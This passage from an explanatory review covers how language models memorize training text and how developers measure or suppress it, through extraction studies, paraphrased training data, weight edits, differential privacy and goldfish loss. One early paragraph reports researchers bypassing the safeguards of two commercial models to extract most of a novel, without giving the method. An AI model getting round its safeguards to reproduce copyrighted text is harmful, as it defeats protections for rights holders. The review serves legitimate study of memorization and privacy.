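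### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can filter its answers and train it to refuse requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether users could still extract books. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on 13 books. They gave each model a sentence or two from the beginning of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact copies of passages at least 100 words long.

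Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Gemini produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok produced 70.3%. Gemini's longest nearly exact stretch was 9,070 words. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards of the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the novel and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

Most of the experiments yielded 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. But even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

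These figures show how much text researchers could extract, not how much users typically see. Most come from a single run, and the researchers adjusted each model's settings to get as much text as they could. They warn against using the results to rank the models, since each one ran under different conditions. The figures also probably underestimate how much the models had memorized, because a refusal or a departure from the original text can end the output early.

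Newer models have since replaced all four, and the percentages are not a reliable guide to the leading models of late 2026, whose training data and safeguards may be quite different.

### What developers report

Some developers measure memorization and publish the results with new models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) defines the memorization rate as the share of a model's outputs that match its training data. According to the report, the Gemini 2 and 2.5 models memorize long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models, and Google saw no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. Approximate matches have also become rarer, but they now make up a larger share of memorized outputs. Google calls approximate memorization less severe. That is true for a password but less so for a novel, because a few changed words make little difference to the reader.

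Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the method in more detail. The developers took about a million samples spread evenly across the parts of the training data and ran the standard 50-token test. The memorization rate fell with successive generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, which they trained with differential privacy. But an even sample contains few of the much-repeated passages that models are most likely to reproduce, and outside researchers who targeted such passages have since recovered some from VaultGemma.

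Google's reported memorization rates have fallen, while newer Llama models memorized more of particular books. These findings can both be true because the companies train their models differently and the tests measure different things. Google averages over a huge sample of text, while the book study measures individual works. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three quarters of a famous novel even though its model family has a low reported rate. An average over a million samples doesn't show whether a model can reproduce one particular text, which is what a rights holder or a person worried about a phone number needs to know.

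## Whether memory for wording can be separated from memory for facts

Developers can suppress recitation with little loss of factual knowledge only if a model's memory for wording can be separated from its memory for facts. If the same weights hold both, a developer who stops a model from reciting a novel may also make it worse at giving the date of a treaty. Outsiders can't test this on commercial models because they can't change the training data and retrain them. Some researchers have retrained smaller models on altered data, and others have edited the weights of trained models.

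### The Hubble experiment

For *Hubble*, researchers trained eight main models. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each of the four combinations, the researchers trained a standard model and another whose training data also contained texts they had inserted on purpose:

- **Copyright.** Passages of 1,000 characters from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, and sentences for which the researchers held back an equivalent paraphrase.
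- **Privacy.** Invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a university and an email address, along with court records and chat logs.
- **Tests.** Questions and answers from several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects.

The researchers inserted each text into the training data a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. They also deleted matching documents from the web text so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one. The texts that were never inserted serve as matched controls.

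A famous novel usually has many copies online, and people also discuss it a great deal. The random draw separates these two causes. When the number of copies was the same, the 1-billion-weight model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-weight model did only slightly better on the popular ones. Models therefore probably recite famous novels more because there are many copies of them than because people discuss them.

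### Larger datasets, early placement and model size

The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, although both had seen the same inserted texts the same number of times. The researchers call this dilution and found it for nearly every kind of text they tested.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. The researchers trained six further models with the texts inserted during only part of the training. A model trained on them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Memorization rose during the insertions and faded afterwards, so the researchers recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

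That advice works only if the text does not reappear later in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked verbatim recall in Pythia, an older family of open models, and found that much of the memorization happened early in training. This is compatible with the Hubble result if later copies kept reinforcing the model's memory of the passages, as copies of a popular novel probably would.

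Whereas dilution reduced memorization, the larger model, with 8 billion weights, memorized more than the smaller one and needed fewer copies to do so.

Dilution and early placement reduce the risk that a model will reveal a phone number, but they are poor tools for selective suppression. They weakened recall of both biographical details and book passages, so they would presumably also weaken recall of a treaty's date if it appeared in only a few documents.

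### Biographies in hundreds of wordings

The paraphrase models test the separation more directly. The researchers replaced the copies of each biography with an equal number of paraphrases written by another language model, so 256 identical copies became 256 different wordings. A program checked that every version still contained every detail. The researchers did the same with the MMLU questions and trained a model of each size on 100 billion tokens.

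They then tried to extract the personal details. In the easiest test, the prompt contained the rest of the original biography, and the model had to pick the missing detail from a list. With a prompt this close to the original text, the 8-billion-weight model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases was right 89%.

When the prompt gave only the person's name, the result reversed. At high repetition, the larger model trained on paraphrases revealed details more often than the one trained on exact copies. The result also depended on model size, since the researchers could not get the 1-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases to write out the details at all.

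By contrast, both paraphrase models scored no better than chance on the original MMLU questions, even though they were trained on reworded versions of those questions and their answers.

### What this means for copyright, privacy and tests

Rewording looks promising for copyright. The Hubble researchers tested whether models favour a sentence from their training data over an equivalent one, and found that they began to do so after as few as four copies. A model trained only on a paraphrase of a novel should therefore learn the paraphrase's wording and not the author's, although the researchers did not train a model on reworded novels. The developer would still have to copy the novel to make the paraphrase, and a close paraphrase could itself infringe.

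Rewording training data can weaken privacy. An attacker who wants John Smith's phone number usually starts with his name, not the rest of the page the number came from, and the larger paraphrase model leaked more with that kind of prompt. A developer who replaced exact copies with paraphrases might even see the standard extraction rate fall while the phone number became easier to obtain.

A model can also link people to information that no document states outright. For the chat logs, the researchers removed the speakers' personality descriptions and inserted only their conversations. Given a description and ten usernames, the larger model picked the right username up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

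The Hubble result seems reassuring for tests, but it comes from weak models. The standard 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model this weak may have learned something from the paraphrases that it could not use in a multiple-choice test. The version trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9%, but the researchers did not train a paraphrase model on that much data.

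Other evidence suggests that training on reworded test questions does raise scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports on further training with texts that match test questions in content but not in wording. Scores rose even on other questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. A developer who deletes only exact copies of test questions therefore can't assume that reworded ones haven't raised the score.

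Memory tied to wording can also lower a model's score. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank to fill with one of two people or things, as in "Anna lent Maria money because ___ was broke". Each question has a twin in which a small change, such as "rich" for "broke", reverses the answer. The Hubble models did worse on the twins of memorized questions, and on memorized questions in a new format, than on unseen questions. Under these conditions, the models seem to have memorized answers to specific sentences without learning anything useful about the task.

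### How varied text makes a fact usable

An earlier experiment helps explain why the paraphrase model produced more information when given only a name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and finally tested them with questions about the other half.

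Models trained on one fixed biography per person learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed on the questions. Most of the right answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name.

| Biographies in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
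|---|---|
| One per person, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different words, in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The rise to 96.6% thus came from varied wording and varied order together, and order seems to have mattered more.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read details from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed text per person, the classifier could not identify the person's employer until the word just before it, where it was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, roughly as "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify all six details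 almost perfectly near the start, before the model had read any of them, because the model had linked them to the name.

The same pattern appears in the Hubble models trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only a name and nationality, details late in the biography were generally harder to extract than early ones, except for email addresses.

A model can memorize a text and still be unable to answer a question about it. This gives the person in the text only limited protection, because anyone who has the beginning of the document can ask the model to continue it. The model may also learn to answer questions about someone who appears on only a single, unvaried page. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about everyone else. It had apparently learned to attach details to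 names in general. Commercial models train on many varied accounts of famous people, so they may be able to link John Smith to his number from a single page.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between storing a fact about someone and being able to retrieve it from a particular name. So a privacy test that tries only "John Smith" might miss a number that the model would give for "J. A. Smith".

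### Retelling a text instead of paraphrasing it

Later studies reached different results on how much paraphrasing helps. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difference to batch size, the number of text segments a model processes before each weight update. In their experiments, paraphrases helped at small batch sizes, but the benefit shrank or vanished at larger ones. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and found large gains, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048 and found that paraphrasing hurt. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hubble models used batches of 1,024. However, those models were also trained on up to 256 versions of a biography, while Lee and colleagues used nine paraphrases of each document.

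Retellings had a more dependable effect. Lee and colleagues took 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports and had a language model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained existing models on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of relevant text the same. In the version closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-weight model gave these results:

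| Text added in training | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that saw only retellings learned more of the facts and less of the wording. It answered the most questions correctly but was worse than the model trained on the originals at predicting missing words in near-original sentences. The gains are modest, and a 1-billion-weight model benefited little in a similar experiment. But the advantage grew with model size, which makes the method more relevant to commercial models.

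Separating memory for wording from memory for facts is the most useful separation for a developer who wants a model to learn the content of textbooks or news articles without being able to recite them. It would not help the model quote a source exactly or stop it from revealing a phone number.

### Early evidence that recitation uses ordinary language ability

A developer whose model already recites training text would need to find the memorized wording in the weights and remove it, because changing the training data would no longer help. The first careful attempts at removal suggested that it would be very hard.

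Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on almost the same data, except that one copy's data also included some new passages repeated several times. Better models memorized longer stretches of these passages. Models also usually memorized ordinary text better than the same tokens in random order. This suggests that recitation is not a simple lookup, because grammar and sense should make little difference to a lookup.

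The copy trained without the passages could already predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens, because they followed from ordinary English. To study the rest, the researchers transplanted internal states from the copy trained on the passages into the copy trained without them. This often made the second copy produce the next memorized token, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second copy used its own weights for that layer's calculation. So a model seems to store part of a passage and produce the rest using its general knowledge of language. Later work on memorization sinks, parts of a network set aside during training to hold memorized text, found a similar entanglement between memorized text and general language ability.

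Huang and colleagues also doubted that models memorize passages they have seen only once. When they inspected apparent cases of this, they found near-copies that a search had missed, or text that followed an obvious pattern. In their test, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could repeat only about 12 tokens after one exposure. These results cast some doubt on the high extraction rate that Al Sahili and colleagues reported for passages that supposedly occurred once.

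Finally, the researchers tested three ways of making a small model forget memorized passages. After two of them, the model could still produce 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts. When they shifted the start or end of the prompt or replaced words with similar ones, the figure rose to 56%. The third method held up better against these changes but often made the model repeat itself. They concluded that developers would struggle to isolate verbatim recall without damaging the model.

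### Loss curvature in plain terms

A year later, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to remove much more recitation without a list of passages to forget. Their method relies on the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the trained weights in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of small changes to many weights. Near the end of training, for a small step of size ε in direction v:

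rise in loss ≈ ½ × ε² × curvature(v)

A small nudge does a lot of damage in a direction with high curvature but barely matters in a flat one, where the curvature is close to zero.

Reciting a memorized passage depends on precise weight settings, so the loss for that passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and zero for 9,999 others, while another, which helps with grammar, has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. Averaged over the 10,000 passages, the first has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has a curvature of 1, so the direction used for memorization looks ten times flatter.

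Merullo and colleagues used this difference to edit OLMo 2 7B, an open model.

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights they studied, they recorded the inputs and how strongly the loss responded to changes in the outputs.
2. They split each table into components and gave each one a curvature score, λ × μ. Here μ measures how strongly typical inputs use the component, and λ measures how strongly the loss responds to its output.
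3. They kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in only three of the model's 32 layers.

### What the edit removed and what it spared

The researchers tested the edited model on passages from its training data and on historical quotations, which the original model could almost always complete. They also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

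| Task | Before | After | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Complete historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
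| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Besides its effects on facts and arithmetic, the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84.

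Recitation fell much further than factual recall, which shows that the two don't depend on exactly the same weights. But the loss on factual questions was still large, at 13 to 21 points, and the rarest facts suffered most. The model's ability to name a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while its ability to name a country's largest city barely changed. According to the long-tail argument, rare facts are the ones a model most needs to memorize. An assistant that can look them up would lose less, since the edited model still answered well from a supplied text.

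The damage to arithmetic complicates the explanation. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit may have removed many memorized sums, or it may have removed a precise calculating mechanism that most text never uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The method therefore separates what many texts use from what few texts use. Verbatim passages mostly depend on what few texts use and logic on what many use, with facts and arithmetic in between.

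The edit also doesn't separate text that people want a model to recite from text they don't. In sample outputs, the edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly but lost the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which anyone may quote. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the model kept most of the wording and added "London" to the address. That would count as a success under an exact-match test, but a rights holder might still object.

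The researchers also tested BalancedSubnet, a more targeted rival technique, which they trained on a list of memorized passages to choose individual weights to switch off. On other passages from the same source, it reduced recitation to 6.0%, while the model's PopQA score fell only from 80.7% to 77.9%. But the model's score on another factual test fell by well over half. The technique also left 60% of the historical quotations intact, and the model often produced nonsense in place of a memorized passage. BalancedSubnet thus suppressed wording with less harm on some factual tests, but mainly for the kind of text on its list.

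Both methods held up better against shifted prompts than the methods Huang and colleagues had tested. When the prompts were shifted, the longest matching stretch grew from about 7 tokens to 13 with the curvature edit, and from 19 to 35 with one of the older methods. So the pessimism of 2024 was partly wrong about suppression. It may still be right about removal, since Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully erased the passages and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

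### Keeping one fact and losing another

The case for separation is strongest when choosing training text, because a developer can teach facts through retellings without teaching the original wording. The advantage of doing so seems to grow with model size. Separation is only partial once a model has been trained. Researchers can then remove most recitation and preserve most reasoning, but the model loses many rare facts.

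Neither approach helps much when the developer wants to keep one memory and lose another of the same kind. *Hubble* tested three unlearning methods on its largest model. The goal was to remove half of the book passages and biographies that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. None of the methods achieved this. All of them weakened the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep, and the results were broadly the same when the training included those texts as examples to preserve.

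This matters most for privacy, where a developer may want a model to keep a company's support line and lose John Smith's number.

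## What it costs to suppress verbatim recall during pretraining

Removing a passage from a finished model tends to damage its recall of rare facts and its arithmetic, so a developer may prefer to stop the model from memorizing the passage during pretraining. The Hubble experiments showed that using a larger dataset and placing sensitive text early in training both reduce memorization. Developers can also delete extra copies of a text, limit how much any one example changes the weights, leave some tokens out of the training loss, or steer what the model memorizes into neurons that they later delete.

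### Removing duplicates

Verbatim recall rises with repetition, so the simplest remedy is to remove duplicate documents and long duplicate passages from the training data, keeping one copy of each. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the early evidence. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that deduplication greatly reduced memorization without hurting performance on other tasks, and Kandpal and colleagues found that it made extraction attacks less successful.

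Models trained on deduplicated data can still recite many passages. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used 20,000 recitable passages for each of two Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The passages came from a public list that counts any exact completion, so some may be predictable rather than memorized.

Deduplication is difficult because web pages rarely repeat exactly. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article that many sites publish with different headlines, advertisements and footers. A search for exact duplicates treats these pages as different texts. Famous passages are even harder to remove because they appear in essays and reviews that are otherwise original. A developer is unlikely to delete a thousand student essays because each one quotes "Four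 score and seven years ago". Deduplication therefore has the least effect on the lines that people quote most, which is desirable for the Gettysburg Address but not for the best-known pages of a copyrighted novel.

Large models may also memorize text after very little repetition. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, continued training Llama models on Wikipedia articles and checked whether each model could write the last 50 tokens of an article exactly. Models with up to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1% of the articles even after six passes. Two 70-billion-weight models memorized 47% and 67% after six passes, and about 5% after one. Singh and colleagues conclude that even perfect deduplication may not prevent memorization once a model is big enough. They may be right, but Llama's original training data also included Wikipedia, so the models had probably already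 been trained on these articles before the single pass.

Deduplication usually does little harm, but some repetition is useful. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, mixed a few children's stories into a large web dataset. A model that saw the stories repeatedly predicted new stories better than one that saw each story once. Developers often repeat their best sources for this reason, and a developer who removes every repeat loses this benefit.

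### How differential privacy works

Deduplication promises nothing about any particular page. Differential privacy does make a promise. It compares two training runs, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset with a single protected unit blanked out, and limits how much the results can differ. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair of datasets D and D′, taken in either order, and any set S of possible trained models:

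Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε means stricter protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the main limit.

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. If only one sequence in the training data gives John Smith's phone number, a model trained without it might have a one in a million chance of completing the number correctly. Training with that sequence can raise the chance to at most e² times that, or about 7.4 in a million, plus about one in nine billion for δ. This limit applies to the trained model itself, so it holds even if an attacker has the weights and unlimited time.

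Developers achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of text.

1. For each sequence separately, the program calculates the gradient, which is the change in the weights that would make the model predict that sequence better.
2. It clips the gradient. If the change is larger than a fixed limit, the program scales it down to the limit, so an unusual sequence cannot pull the weights harder than the limit allows.
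3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the weights.

The noise hides the contribution of any one sequence, but the model can still learn a pattern that thousands of sequences share. Large batches help because the shared signal grows while the noise stays the same size. *VaultGemma* reports an average of about 518,000 sequences per update over 100,000 updates. Training this very small model therefore meant processing about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over a 13-trillion-token dataset. The developers also shortened the sequences to make such large batches practical.

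### What differential privacy does to ability and facts

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
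| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers say that differentially private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of that gap may come from Gemma 2's training data and older recipe, which VaultGemma uses. But the pattern of losses is consistent with the theory, since trivia scores fell the most, by nearly three quarters, and many trivia answers depend on facts that few documents mention.

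Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models also state more falsehoods. They further trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. The model then wrote articles on the same topics, and a program checked each claim. The last row of the table gives GPT-J's scores before this further training.

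| Further training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |

With the stricter setting, the model apparently learned nothing useful about the AI topics, most of which did not exist when its original training data ended. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI topics could be chance, but human graders saw the same tendency. Among the more accurate articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy from the start, was also less accurate than ordinary Gemma models.

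This is partly because noise flattens the model's predictions. A private model gives more probability to alternatives, some of them wrong, and it still has to pick one. Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in the training data and found that a private model learned it only after it had recurred several times. Under stricter settings, even the highest frequencies they tried were not enough. That is the intended result for John Smith's phone number, but an obscure treaty's date is just as rare, and the method cannot treat the two differently.

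### When many documents contain the same secret

The guarantee applies to one protected unit at a time. If *k* sequences contain the same phone number, the limit on the ratio of probabilities weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and five sequences, the one-in-a-million chance from the earlier example could rise to about 2%. With seven sequences, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times and state that each repeat counts as a separate unit.

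These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far lower, although outsiders have recovered some frequently repeated passages from VaultGemma. Deduplication would strengthen the guarantee by removing repeated units, but it would not help with a secret that many people mention in different words, such as the names in the Panama Papers.

### Goldfish loss

A method called goldfish loss targets exact wording directly. Hans and colleagues leave some tokens out of the usual penalty for poor predictions:

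L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the *i*-th token, P is the probability the model gives it, Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them, so when it generates the passage, it has to guess at each gap.

The gaps must fall in the same places every time the passage recurs. If a program exempted a random quarter of the tokens from the penalty in each copy, the chance that a given token would be exempt in all of ten copies would be about one in a million, and the model would soon learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash, a calculation that turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If the number falls in the lowest quarter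 of the range, the program exempts the next token. A much shorter context would interfere with learning ordinary phrases. With seven tokens, for example, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

Suppose training omits one token in four, and the model guesses each omitted token correctly 60% of the time and has memorized the rest perfectly. A 50-token passage has about 12.5 omitted tokens, so the model recites it without an error with probability 0.6^12.5, or about 0.2%. An error-free recitation is even less likely for longer texts. The Gettysburg Address, at roughly 300 tokens, would have 75 omitted tokens, and even a model that guessed each one correctly 95% of the time would recite the whole speech correctly only about 2% of the time.

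In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss that omitted one token in four. They then trained models with about 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 articles repeated 50 times each. With one token in three or four omitted, the models' continuations mostly overlapped with the originals no more than those of a model that had never seen the articles. Singh and colleagues found that omitting half the tokens reduced recall in Llama models with 70 and 405 billion weights to about the level for articles left out of the further training.

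The main drawback of suppressing verbatim recall is extra computation. A model that learns from three tokens in four has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Hans and colleagues compared models trained with and without suppression that had learned from the same number of tokens. The models predicted new text about equally well, and suppression did not consistently lower scores on standard benchmarks.

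### What a goldfish model still reveals

Models trained this way can still reveal what a text says. After the 100 passes, the goldfish model scored 75% for similarity in meaning to the original articles, compared with 97% for a model trained the ordinary way and 5% for one that had not trained on them. That is good for factual recall and possibly for copyright.

Goldfish loss protects short personal details poorly because it depends on long stretches of identical text. Suppose John Smith's number takes up four tokens. If the program omits one token in four, there is a 32% chance that it omits none of the number. If the number also appears elsewhere after different words, the hash changes and so do the omitted tokens, so the model may end up training on every digit.

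Outsiders can also still tell that a text was in the training data. One test, which wrongly flagged one new article in 1,000, recognized 99.75% of the repeated articles after ordinary training and 88.5% after training with one token in four omitted. A cruder test's detection rate fell from 97.6% to 8.5%. With the better test, an author who suspects that a company trained on her book could still have some evidence, even if the model did not continue a chapter.

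### Apertus and the 2% mask

The largest published use of goldfish loss is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained both on 15 trillion tokens (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025). They left only one token in 50 out of the loss, using a hash of the preceding 50 tokens to choose which.

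Xu and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including excerpts from old books that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They gave each model the opening of an excerpt and measured how much of the next 500 tokens it reproduced in the right order, allowing for gaps. Unrelated books score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-weight model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while the one trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

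Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran a similar test on Apertus, with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Both models had an overlap score of about 0.18, whether a book excerpt had appeared 128 times in training or never. The models often fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding, which could have made recall look artificially low, so the researchers repeated the test on the larger model with random sampling. This produced normally varied text, and the overlap stayed just as low.

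After the researchers set aside repetitive material such as tables, only 22 of 10,672 excerpts reached an overlap of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web contains many versions of these texts with different line breaks and spacing. One extra token changes the hash, so the program omits different tokens from each version, and the model can learn from one version what it missed in another. People may well want a model to recite these texts, but the model retained them only because their formatting happened to vary. It could memorize a popular copyrighted novel in the same way if many slightly different copies were online.

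### Why so few gaps might be enough

A 2% mask affects recall of long texts partly because the model has to guess every omitted token correctly. A 500-token ending contains about ten omitted tokens, and a model that guesses each one correctly 60% of the time gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time. One wrong token can also throw off everything after it, because the model then has to continue from a sequence it was never trained on. In the earlier experiments by Hans and colleagues, most recitations failed at or before the first omitted token.

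But a 50-token passage would contain only one gap on average, and the same model would recite all of it 60% of the time. By this reasoning, Apertus should often recite dozens of tokens before it fails, but its longest exact match averaged about 6 tokens out of 500, even for excerpts it was trained on 128 times. The average was 5 for excerpts it was never trained on.

The reason is not established in these papers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that the gaps prevent the model from building a continuous chain from the opening tokens, which usually trigger recitation. Dilution may also explain the result, because 128 copies are a tiny part of 15 trillion tokens. The test by Hernández-Cano and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because it compares seen excerpts with unseen ones. The tests by Xu and colleagues isolate the effect of the mask, since the ordinary and goldfish models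 saw the same data, but they don't show why masking 2% of tokens works so well.

It is also unclear how well such a sparse mask would resist a determined attacker. Hans and colleagues tried an attack using beam search with 30 candidate continuations. A model with one token in three omitted still resisted, but the attack worked better when fewer tokens were omitted.

A sparse mask does little harm. A developer using one needs only about 20.4 billion tokens to match training on 20 billion without it, and the 8-billion-weight goldfish model scored slightly higher than its unmasked counterpart on most benchmarks. Those benchmarks barely tested knowledge, though, and on MMLU the two models scored 27.0% and 24.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Apertus 70B, also trained with a mask, averaged 61.5% on tests of cultural knowledge in many languages, ahead of other fully open models but behind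 Llama 3.3 70B at 69.6%. The mask may not have contributed to that gap, because the Apertus developers also excluded websites that had opted out of AI training.

### Other changes to pretraining

Xu and colleagues also suppressed recitation by changing where a text appears in the training sequence. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with passages that varied from copy to copy. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-weight model's output had an overlap of 0.18 with the rest of the excerpt, compared with 0.97 under the usual arrangement. The model still learned a great deal about the wording, as its perplexity, or effective number of choices per token, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. A court that treats memorized text as a copy might give little weight to the model's failure to recite it. The tests also prompted the model only with text from the excerpt,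 and an attacker might extract more by putting 4,000 tokens of filler before the prompt.

In the same study, smaller batches also reduced recall somewhat and improved most benchmark scores. But developers who want to train quickly on thousands of processors usually prefer large batches, and training with differential privacy requires them.

Many coding models learn to fill in a missing middle section from the text on both sides. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two models with 3 billion weights, one trained this way and one trained in the ordinary order. They had nearly identical benchmark scores. The fill-in model had at least a 0.1% chance of exactly reproducing each of 2,230 passages, out of about 337,000 passages of 32 tokens, compared with 3,279 for the ordinary model. But for text repeated 128 times, the fill-in model reproduced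 more passages, both exactly and in part. Each copy was split at a different point, which seems to have slowed memorization at first without preventing it.

### Memorization sinks

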